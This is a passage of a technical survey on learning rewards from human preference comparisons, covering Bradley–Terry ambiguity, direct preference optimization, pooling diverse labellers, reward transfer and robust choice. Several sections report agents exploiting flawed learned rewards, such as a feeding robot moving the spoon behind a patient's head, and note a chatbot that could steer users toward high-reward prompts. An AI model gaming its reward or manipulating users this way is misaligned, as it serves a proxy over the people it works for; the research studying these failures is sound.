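r′(x, y₁) − r(x, y₁) = r′(x, y₂) − r(x, y₂)

The two rewards therefore differ by the same amount, b(x), on every answer to x. This amount can take any value and can vary from prompt to prompt. Even unlimited labels are not enough to determine it. Potential shaping has the same freedom when both runs in every pair share a starting state.

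Suppose one user asks for the safe dose of a painkiller, and another asks for a cat name. The hidden reward is 3 higher for an accurate dose than for a vague one, and 1 higher for a witty name than for a dull one. A learned reward could add 100 to both names and still fit every label. It would then score a dull name far above an accurate dose. This does no harm, because the chatbot doesn't choose which question it gets. The best answer to each prompt stays the same, and so does the ranking of policies, since every policy's average reward rises by the average of b(x), the amount added for prompt x, over the prompts.

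The constant for each prompt matters if a company wants to pass a question to a human expert whenever the best answer scores below some threshold. It also matters in longer conversations, where a chatbot could increase its reward by steering the user towards prompts with large constants.

### How direct preference optimization uses the constants

Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is the model before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. For a given reward, the best policy is

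π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute this sum in practice, because there are far too many possible answers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around this. Solving the equation for the reward gives

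r(x, y) = λ ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + λ ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts the rewards of two answers. The loss for a label that prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

−ln logistic(λ ln[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − λ ln[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)])

This expression contains only probabilities that the two models can compute, so training can adjust the policy directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Hejna and colleagues' method for learning a policy from regret labels applies the same idea to tasks with many steps.

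For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives A 20% of the time and B 80%, and 88% of labels favour A. The reward gap is then 2. With λ = 1, the odds of A rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e² = 1.85, so the trained policy gives A 65% of the time. The result is the same whether the rewards are 2 and 0 or 102 and 100.

The trained policy also implies a reward for each answer, λ ln(π/π_ref), which is 1.18 for A and −0.82 for B. If the reference policy had given each answer half the time, the same labels would have led to implied rewards of 0.57 and −1.43. The gap is 2 in both cases, but the constant added to both rewards depends on the reference policy. Comparing implied rewards across prompts therefore gives little evidence of which answer people would value more.

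Rafailov and colleagues prove that this method loses no generality. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same best policy, and the method can represent one reward from each such group. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as the usual two-stage approach. GPT-4 chose the new method's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from reinforcement learning.

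### Comparing answers to different prompts

Labellers could also compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. This would reveal the differences between the constants, but Z(x) would no longer cancel, so direct preference optimization wouldn't work in its usual form.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, see no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt when training a separate reward model. In their experiments, existing reward models labelled the comparisons. With 40,000 labels, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts. The benefit was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when the labeller compared the best and worst of ten answers.

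These labellers were programs that could score any answer on a single scale, but a person may not know whether a witty cat name is a better answer than slightly vague advice about a dose.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough for choosing the best of several answers to one prompt, but not when training improves some answers at the expense of others.

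### Two models that each win on one prompt

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always choose the best model if it knows only which answer is better on each prompt. Their proof needs only two models and two prompts. In the example above, suppose that Model 1 gives the accurate dose and the dull name, Model 2 gives the vague dose and the witty name, and users ask the two questions equally often.

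| | Model 1's lead on the dose | Model 2's lead on the name | Model 1's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer P | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Developer Q | 1 | 3 | −1 |

Both developers would label the pairs identically, so any algorithm would choose the same model for both, and one developer would get the wrong model. This case has the same structure as Knox and colleagues' gamble, with chance determining which prompt comes next.

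The problem would disappear if a model could give the best answer to every prompt, but a model in training is limited in how much it may change and what it can represent. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization, and the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it started.

They also prove that two rewards rank all models the same way exactly when one equals the other times a positive multiplier, shared by all prompts, plus a constant that can differ between prompts. A learner therefore needs a common unit of reward to weigh prompts against each other, but not the constants.

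Bradley–Terry labels would provide that unit. Under Developer P's reward, 95% of labels would favour the accurate dose and 73% the witty name, while under Developer Q's, 73% would favour the accurate dose and 95% the witty name. The proof doesn't cover Bradley–Terry labels, because it assumes that each pair always gets the same label.

Whitfill and Slocum object to relying on frequencies, partly for the reasons given earlier. They also asked people to price the improvement from one answer to another, and found that the prices were more tightly clustered than a logistic curve would predict. But this is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because the model describes the noise in repeated judgements of one pair and lets the true gaps vary in any way from pair to pair.

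### Asking what an improvement is worth

These prices were the basis of their alternative. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 judgements of how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, taking roughly 6–10% longer per pair than they would have for a simple choice. A reward model can then learn to make the difference between two rewards match the price. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough accurate prices, this always selects the best available model. They also adapted direct preference optimization to use prices, and tested it in three ways:

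- Labellers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured that model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on choices.
- A reward model supplied both kinds of label for a larger training run. The model trained on reward gaps achieved an average reward 50% higher than the one trained on choices.
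- With the real prices, the two methods picked the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. Weighting each pair by its price widened the difference to 56.7% against 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, training on choices did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%.

The first result is the most direct evidence because it compares the chosen model with what the labellers wanted overall. In the second, the choices recorded only which answer had the higher reward and were never wrong, so a learner had no errors from which to infer the size of the gaps in reward.

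The prices were also hypothetical. To make prices comparable across labellers, the team divided each person's prices by their standard deviation, which also removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

Rating scales are a cheaper way to collect some of this information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that stronger ratings in the public dataset HelpSteer3 predicted whether another labeller would agree. But this doesn't mean the steps on the scale are equally large.

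### One strategy for many prompts

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) measure how much a learner can lose when it has only a ranking of answers. They assume that a pretrained model contains a fixed set of strategies for answering questions, and that further training changes only which strategy it uses for which question. The model can't tell all questions apart, so it must sometimes use the same strategy for a group of different questions. They also assume a labeller who can compare the results of any two strategies on any question and never makes a mistake.

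The simplest case has three questions that the model can't tell apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. With concrete numbers, their example looks like this:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Strategy C is the best overall, though it is not the best on any single question. Standard training picks A, which wins the most comparisons. No other algorithm could reliably do better from these labels, because the labels would be the same if C scored only 0.1 on the first two questions, which would make A the best choice.

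Their Theorem 3.3 extends this to any pretrained model and any training algorithm, provided there are far more questions than strategies or internal states. For some utility function, the best achievable average utility is higher than the trained model's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, this factor is around 10, up to a constant. The result holds even if the utilities of all the strategies add up to 1 on every question, so that no question has higher total stakes than another. But this is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real tasks come close to it.

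Zhao and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning resembles strategy C. Backtracking to check a step helps on hard problems but makes answers to easy ones needlessly long. They took 50 questions for which a model had produced two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them. It usually chose the answer without backtracking. This supports only half of the comparison with strategy C, because the test left out questions on which backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one.

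### Can noise supply the missing sizes?

In the three-question example, Bradley–Terry labels on each question would reveal that C trails A by 0.1 twice and leads it by 0.5 once, so a learner could work out that C is better. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that real noise is a reliable guide to the strength of a preference. They also prove that a different noise model makes the problem worse. In this model, the probability of preferring A to B is

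u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

where u is the utility the learner wants to maximise. This is still a Bradley–Terry model, but the log-odds are now ln u(A) − ln u(B). Labels within one prompt therefore determine ln u up to a constant, and so they determine u only up to a multiplier. An answer that is twice as good wins two-thirds of the comparisons, whether the two answers are worth 2 and 1 or 0.2 and 0.1.

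The constant for each prompt is harmless when utility equals the log-odds score, but under this model it hides how much the prompt matters. The worst-case loss then grows linearly with the number of strategies rather than with its square root.

Labels that compare answers to the same prompt can't show which of the two models is right, because both models fit exactly the same choice frequencies. These frequencies are therefore a good answer to both impossibility results only if one already believes that how often people err depends on differences in utility rather than ratios.

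A small amount of other data could help. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor by using a few actual utilities. The number of utilities required grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Labellers could also choose between whole models that differ on a few prompts, as they did in Whitfill and Slocum's first test.

### A strong minority interest

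So far, all the labels have reflected one reward. Real datasets usually combine labels from many people, and the learner doesn't know who gave which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but for the others this information may determine whether they can afford to go.

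Suppose an answer that mentions the grant lowers the reward by 1 for 80% of the users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. Every user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

| | Share of users | Gain from mentioning the grant | Chance of preferring the answer that mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | −1 | 27% |
| Lower-income | 20% | 10 | over 99.99% |
| All users | 100% | 1.2 on average | 41.5% |

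The log-odds of 41.5% are −0.34, so the fitted reward is lower for the answer that mentions the grant, although mentioning it raises the average reward by 1.2. This error occurs because the logistic curve flattens out. A gain of 10 can make someone almost certain to choose an answer, but their choice still counts as only one label. If both gains were a tenth as large, the curve would be nearly straight over the relevant range, and 53% of labels would correctly favour mentioning the grant.

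More labels wouldn't help, because the same 41.5% would appear if leaving the grant out had a reward 0.34 higher for every user, and then leaving it out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly prove that, even when people never err, no algorithm can always recover even the order of the average rewards from unlimited anonymous comparisons.

### What a pooled fit recovers

They also show that if the data include every pair of answers equally often, the usual fit produces a reward that ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer from the set.

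This can produce rankings that conflict with a majority vote. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C in 60% of comparisons each, while B always beats C. The Borda counts are 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, so the fitted reward puts B first. If the data left out C, A would come first. The result therefore depends on which other answers people compared, as it did when slips made the Bradley–Terry model false.

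Whether B should come first is a matter of judgement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. That may be a good way to avoid answers that many people hate, but it works against the students who need the grant. The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival last.

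The pooled fit does rank answers by average reward in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for labellers who make no errors and whose deviations from the average reward are independent. The deviations must also follow the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution must meet a mild condition on its shape. The grant example violates the same-distribution assumption, because people differ far more about the grant than they would about most other content.

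Labels can also conflict because people received different instructions. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels.

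They then trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when the labels conflict. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the failure rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This helps avoid harm, but it could also penalize answers that mention the grant, since most users dislike reading about it.

### Cycles

Sometimes no reward fits the pooled labels. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each majority implies a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the gaps around the cycle sum to 2.08, but for any reward they must sum to 0. The closest Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a tie for every pair.

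Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, examine how such cycles interact with the features a reward model uses to represent answers. They split the model's avoidable loss into an embedding loss, which comes from treating different answers as the same, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single reward can fit.

In the example, the cycle disappears for a model whose features can't distinguish A from C, because B loses to A and beats C by the same margin and so ties on average with the merged pair. All of the avoidable loss is then embedding loss. If the features separate all three answers, all of it is agreement cost instead. The total is about 0.057 per label in both cases.

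Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the embedding loss and the agreement cost, the two parts of the total that move in opposite directions as the features become more detailed. In experiments with simulated preferences and with real ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as detail increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

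Extra detail in the features isn't harmful in itself. A reward model can always ignore it, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit, more detailed features can't increase the total loss. If an intermediate level of detail were best, the reason would have to be limits on the data, the fitting or the rewards that the model may use. The theory does establish that better features can't remove a disagreement between people.

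### Knowing who gave which label

When labels on a pair split evenly, everyone may be guessing, or half the people may firmly prefer one answer and half the other. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same people twice can. Asking twice also separates slips from different standards. If two people disagree with each other more often than one person changes their answer, the difference between the two rates measures how much of the conflict is lasting.

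An even split can come from people with firm preferences on both sides, or from people who have no preference but pick an answer because the form requires one. Letting people abstain reveals how common these forced choices are. Saravanan and colleagues show that a learner needs both repeated labels and the option to abstain to tell all the possibilities apart.

Repeated labels show that a disagreement is lasting, but not necessarily how much the outcome matters to each person. In the grant example, a learner that knew who gave each label could estimate each person's reward gap from their own log-odds, then average the gaps, which would give the correct figure of 1.2. But a gap as large as 10 takes a great many labels to measure. The learner could reduce that number by pooling what it learns about each person across many prompts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure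 of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that if everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, a policy that follows the average of their weights maximises average welfare.

Averaging also assumes that everyone is equally consistent for a given gap in reward. Otherwise, someone who makes fewer careless choices will appear to have stronger preferences and will have more influence on the result.

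In HelpSteer2, three to five people labelled each pair, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found clear disagreement about which answer was better in 24% of cases. These methods need several people to label the same item and a record of who gave each label, but *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few preference datasets have both. PRISM, for example, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item.

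Response times could replace some of this information without identifying anyone. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) assume that people gather noisy evidence until it passes a threshold, so they decide faster when they care more. In the grant example, lower-income students would decide between four and five times as fast as the others, which would show that the minority has more at stake.

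Echenique and colleagues prove that one choice and one response time from each anonymous person are sufficient to estimate the average preference, if there are enough people and they all share the same threshold. On simulated data and real choices between payments at different times, their estimates kept improving with more data, while estimates from choices alone levelled off at the wrong value. But long answers take time to read, so a learner would have to separate reading time from hesitation. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

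## Optimising the learned reward and moving it to a new environment

A learner usually doesn't need to know every detail of the hidden reward. Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole runs leave potential shaping undetermined, but shaping doesn't change which policy is best in the environment where people gave the labels. Even in that environment, though, error-free comparisons can leave a harmful ambiguity, as in Knox and colleagues' gamble.

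People often want to use a learned reward in a new environment, for example when they train a robot in simulation and then deploy it. Two rewards that have the same best policy in the first environment may have different best policies in the second.

### Moving reward between the outcomes of one action

The courier's shortcut is equally likely to return 8 at the door or −2 in the ditch. Suppose a second reward gives 4 at the door and 2 in the ditch. The shortcut still averages 3, so every policy keeps its value. Skalse and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. For every state s and action a, it can change the rewards of the possible outcomes as long as their average stays the same:

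Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′)

Now suppose someone repairs the shortcut, so that it reaches the door 90% of the time.

| | Hidden reward | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut reaches the door | 8 | 4 |
| Shortcut ends in the ditch | −2 | 2 |
| Average before the repair | 3 | 3 |
| Average after the repair | 7 | 3.8 |
| Best policy after the repair (the road returns 6) | shortcut | road |

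Redistribution could have given the repaired shortcut any other average, L. The rewards at the door, x, and in the ditch, y, need only satisfy

0.5x + 0.5y = 3 and 0.9x + 0.1y = L

For L = 100, the solution is x = 124.25 and y = −118.25. In Theorem 4.2, Skalse and colleagues prove that a solution exists for every action whose transition probabilities change, whatever L is, because two different probability distributions always give two independent equations. So if all redistributed rewards fit the data equally well, the data don't limit the average reward of those actions in the new environment.

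This holds however small the change in probabilities is. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the learned reward can then be as far from the true one as the paper's distance measure allows. But a small change in probabilities causes a large error only if the rewards are extreme. If the shortcut's success rate rose only to 51%, the average could be 100 only with rewards of 4,853 and −4,847. If we knew that every reward lies between −10 and 10, the average at 51% would have to be between 2.86 and 3.14, close to the true value of 3.1. At 90%, the same limits allow any average from −2.6 to 8.6.

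### Why it matters how people judge

Comparisons of returns can detect redistribution, because each run has a definite outcome. Given a choice between a shortcut that ends in the ditch and standing down, a Bradley–Terry labeller prefers the shortcut 12% of the time under the hidden reward and 88% of the time under the redistributed reward. This agrees with Theorem 3.9, whose list of ambiguities doesn't include redistribution. If a new environment changes only how often familiar outcomes occur, the learner can average the returns it already knows, weighted by the new probabilities.

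Comparisons based on regret can't distinguish rewards that differ only by redistribution. Taking the shortcut has a regret of 3 under both rewards, whether the robot reaches the door or the ditch. In Lemma C.1, Skalse and colleagues prove that optimal advantages determine the reward only up to redistribution and potential shaping. Any labels that depend only on advantages leave the same ambiguity, so Theorem 4.2 applies to them. A learner that treated the advantages as rewards would still give the shortcut −3 after the repair and would keep taking the road.

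Error-free regret labels could identify the better choice in Knox and colleagues' gamble, but only for the original odds. If the odds change, the labeller has to judge the gamble again.

One way to close the gap is to assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, so it cannot be redistributed between outcomes. This assumption is false in the courier task, where it would fix the shortcut's reward at 3 in every environment.

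A better option is to collect labels in more than one environment. Noisy regret labels would show that the shortcut beats standing down by an average of 3 before the repair and 7 after it. Together, these averages give the correct rewards of 8 and −2. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to demonstrations. Its algorithm chooses the available transition probabilities that should reveal most about the reward, and an expert then acts under them. This needed substantially fewer demonstrations than passive selection. The guarantee for new environments still includes an error from any part of the reward that the chosen environments didn't reveal.

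### New steps and new discount factors

When a reward is learned from Bradley–Terry comparisons of returns, the main risk in a new environment is a step that no earlier run contained. If a storm makes a slide from the lane into the ditch possible, the old labels contain no information about the reward for that step. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the second depends mostly on how the algorithm happens to generalise.

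Potential shaping can also become harmful if episodes end in new places. Reward A in the courier task gave the two road moves 1 and 5 instead of −2 and 8. Suppose roadworks now block the lane and end the episode there. Taking the road returns −2 under the hidden reward but +1 under Reward A, so a robot trained on Reward A would drive into the dead end instead of standing down. Comparisons of whole runs couldn't have ruled Reward A out, because no earlier run ended in the lane.

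A new discount factor can have a similar effect. At γ = 0.9, a path with rewards of 0 and then 10 returns 9, and so does its shaped version with rewards of 4.5 and then 5. Both are better than an alternative that gives a reward of 6 immediately and ends. At γ = 0.5, the original path returns 5, so the alternative is better, but the shaped version returns 7. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that data that potential shaping leaves unchanged can't guarantee the right optimal policies under a different discount factor, unless actions have no influence on the next state.

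Bradley–Terry labels on clips of every length avoid both problems with shaping, but they still give no information about the reward for steps that are possible only in the new environment.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

A reward learned from a limited number of labels can fail even when the environment stays the same. Suppose a data set contains 1,000 runs, and in one of them the robot drives into a river. If the learned reward wrongly ranks this run first but orders all the others correctly, it gets at most 0.2% of the possible pairs wrong, yet an agent that maximises it will drive into the river every time.

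Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this pattern in three simulated tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They produced runs of varying quality by adding noise to an expert policy, and a program compared the runs using the true reward. They fitted a reward to 52,326 comparisons, tested it on 1,770 comparisons of new runs, and then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

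| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success after training on it | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the much better policy trained on the true reward, so poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain the failures. The data were also less extensive than one might expect from the number of comparisons, since 324 runs are enough to form 52,326 pairs.

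In the feeding task, nearly all the runs approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore relied on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, rather than the distance between them. In front of the face, the two give the same ranking. But a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth has a signed difference of −10, which the learned reward scored higher than 0, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

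In the reaching task, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards in the training data. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin at speeds far beyond any in that data. Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input greatly improved the policy. The same change didn't help in the feeding task, where the true reward depends on the misleading feature.

Adding Bradley–Terry noise to the labels made the policies far worse, although test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels. The same noise would be informative with unlimited labels. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for straying from the training data, which made performance worse still. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough. Performance improved drastically only when the team gave the reward model an input that directly recorded whether the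 robot had scratched the itch.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion. It can also arise when an agent trains on the true reward. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always on the right, so an agent may learn to run right rather than to collect the coin.

An incorrect learned reward may do no damage until the environment changes. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward that was fitted to true reward values rather than comparisons. It differed substantially from the true reward, yet it trained policies almost as good as those trained on the true reward. But in a modified environment, it would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

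### Training a new agent on an old reward

Collecting labels throughout training, as the 2017 team did, would catch some of these errors, because people would soon see the spoon behind the patient's head and rank that behaviour lower. But labels collected this way mostly cover the current agent's behaviour, so a reward fitted to them may be good enough to guide that agent but useless for training another.

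McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained an agent and a reward model together, using 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips that a program labelled with Bradley–Terry noise. They then froze the reward and used it to train new agents from scratch. They varied the original agent's training from 1 million to 8 million total steps but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents with each reward.

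Longer training gave the original agent a higher true return, but it made the new agents worse. With 8 million steps, the comparisons mostly showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect this left the reward model with too few examples of the stages between bad and good running, which a new agent has to pass through. The effect didn't appear in a small grid world, so it may depend on the task.

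In a larger grid world with two rooms, the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original agents rarely visited the other room, and some of the learned rewards gave it falsely high values. Many new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with some earning close to nothing. Averaging five reward models removed these failures. If the models' errors are independent, averaging cuts the typical error by 55%, so a falsely high value is less likely to exceed the real reward. Averaging wouldn't correct a mistake that all five models share, such as one caused by a misleading pattern in the labels.

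McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward can't train a new agent is really a way of learning a policy, and they recommend retraining as a standard test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran this test on a method that starts with an imperfect reward and corrects it. New agents did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the new agent trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. A reward that passes a retraining test may therefore still fail under longer training.

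### Asking people for their reasons

A preference label doesn't show which feature the person cared about. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A fixed language model turns the reason into a vector, and a trainable network does the same for each trajectory. The method splits each trajectory's vector into a part parallel to the reason's vector and a part perpendicular to it. Training makes the parallel part explain the preference. In one version, it also penalises any difference between the two trajectories' rewards from the perpendicular part.

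In their main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward still ranked the correct trajectory first. The table shows the results for picking up a cube.

| Training | Accuracy with swapped colours, from object data | Accuracy with swapped colours, from images |
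|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54% | 17% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 71% | 53% |
| Four tasks, with reasons | 77% | 96% |

With the original colours, all three were at least 98% accurate from object data and 83% accurate from images. Reasons helped most with images. Much of the improvement from object data came from training on several tasks, which broke the link between size and colour.

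The reasons probably depend on that variety too. If the larger cube were always red, a network could satisfy the reason "the cube is larger" by detecting red. Because the same reason also applied to tasks with a large blue cube, detecting red was not enough to satisfy it.

The method may not need a reason for every label. When Hwang and colleagues trained on two tasks and kept reasons for only a quarter of the labels, accuracy from object data was 78%, against 82% when every label had one. In a separate set of tasks, reasons raised accuracy from 55% to 66% on a task absent from the training data. But a program supplied all the labels and reasons, so these experiments don't show how well the method would handle vague or mistaken explanations from people.

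### Choosing well under every reward that fits

Even with richer feedback, several rewards may fit. The usual approach is to pick one of them, often by accident of training, and act as though it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose considering all of them. If F is the set of rewards that fit the feedback, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x when r is the true reward, the learner should choose the x that minimises

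max over r in F of L(r, x)

The loss from choosing a policy for a new environment is the best possible value there minus the value of the chosen policy.

In the repaired-shortcut example, the regret labels date from before the repair and rewards are known to lie between −10 and 10, so the shortcut could now be worth anything from −2.6 to 8.6. The road is worth 6. Always taking the road loses at most 2.6, and always taking the shortcut loses at most 8.6. The robust policy takes the shortcut 23% of the time, which limits the loss to 2.0 in either extreme case. A pessimistic learner would instead always take the road.

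Under the hidden reward, the robust policy earns about 6.2, which is about 0.8 less than the shortcut's 7. The approach limits the loss from ambiguity and measures how much could remain, which can help a developer decide whether to collect more labels. If the rewards had no known bounds, the possible loss would be infinite, and the calculation would give no useful guarantee.

Lazzati and Metelli also built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value among the rewards that fit the feedback, and returns the midpoint. The error is at most half the distance between those extremes. In a small simulated road task, six pieces of feedback left a range from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned 0.20, with a possible error of 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary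 reward that fits could have doubled the possible error to 1.64. The range included positive and negative values, so the feedback didn't determine which policy was better.

In principle, the same approach could prevent the failure in the feeding task. Signed difference and distance both fit the comparisons and favour the same behaviour in front of the patient's face, so a robust policy would gain nothing by moving the spoon behind the head. But this requires searching over every reward that a neural network could represent, which Rob-ReL doesn't do. The guarantee also depends on the true reward fitting the comparisons. Rob-ReL treats each comparison as a strict constraint, so a single mistaken label can exclude the true reward.

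## A transformer that learns a new task from comparisons in its input

Lazzati and Metelli's robust learner guards against every reward that fits the comparisons. A learner with experience of many similar tasks can instead work out which of those rewards are likely. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) built such a learner from a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained it on many tasks, then gave it comparisons from a new task as input and let it act. Its weights stayed fixed, so it learned about the new task only from its input, or context. *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* had already used this approach to adapt language models to individual users.

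### Two forms of feedback

In the first form, the labeller compares two actions at every step, and the episode continues with the preferred one. A program generated the labels by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the actions' optimal advantages, so each label depended on the two actions' regret at that step.

In the second form, the labeller compares two whole trajectories, and the program applies the same formula to their undiscounted cumulative returns. This gives the learner much less information, because in a task with 100 steps, a context contains one trajectory label instead of 100 step labels.

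Dong and colleagues tested three methods and a baseline, DPT, which Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

| Method | What it receives about a new task | What it learns from in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | steps with their rewards | optimal actions |
| DP²T | comparisons of either form | optimal actions |
| ICPO | step comparisons | step comparisons |
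| ICRG | one trajectory comparison and an unlabelled trajectory | trajectory comparisons |

DPT learns to predict the best action in a given state from a record of steps and rewards in the same task. DP²T replaces the rewards with comparisons. Pretraining still requires optimal actions for every task, so Dong and colleagues use DP²T mainly to test whether comparisons contain enough information to act on.

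ICPO needs no optimal actions. It uses the same substitution as direct preference optimization, with a reference policy that chooses actions at random. For a preferred action a⁺ and a rejected action a⁻ in state s, training maximises

ln logistic(β [ln T(a⁺ | s, D) − λ ln T(a⁻ | s, D)])

Here T is the policy, D is the context, β is a scaling constant and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, a policy that gives the two actions probabilities of 1% and 0.01% would score as well as one that gives them 90% and 0.9%, because both ratios are 100. But the first policy almost always takes some other action. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the first policy scores ln 0.5 and the second about ln 0.9, so training favours the second. The policy's log-odds equal the gap in advantage in Hejna and colleagues' method, but they no longer do with this change to λ.

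### The trajectory-level objective

ICRG, the method for trajectory comparisons, first turns the comparisons into rewards:

1. A transformer, R, takes a labelled pair of trajectories, D, and any state and action, and outputs an estimated reward. Training adjusts R to maximise the sum, over all the labelled pairs, of

   ln logistic(Σ R(s⁺, a⁺ | D) − Σ R(s⁻, a⁻ | D))

   where the first sum runs along the preferred trajectory and the second along the other one.
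2. R then assigns a reward to every step of the pretraining trajectories.
3. A second transformer learns a policy from these trajectories and rewards. It imitates the actions in the data but gives more weight to those that led to higher returns than usual.
4. In a new task, the system receives one labelled pair and one unlabelled trajectory. R adds rewards to the unlabelled trajectory, which then becomes the policy's context.

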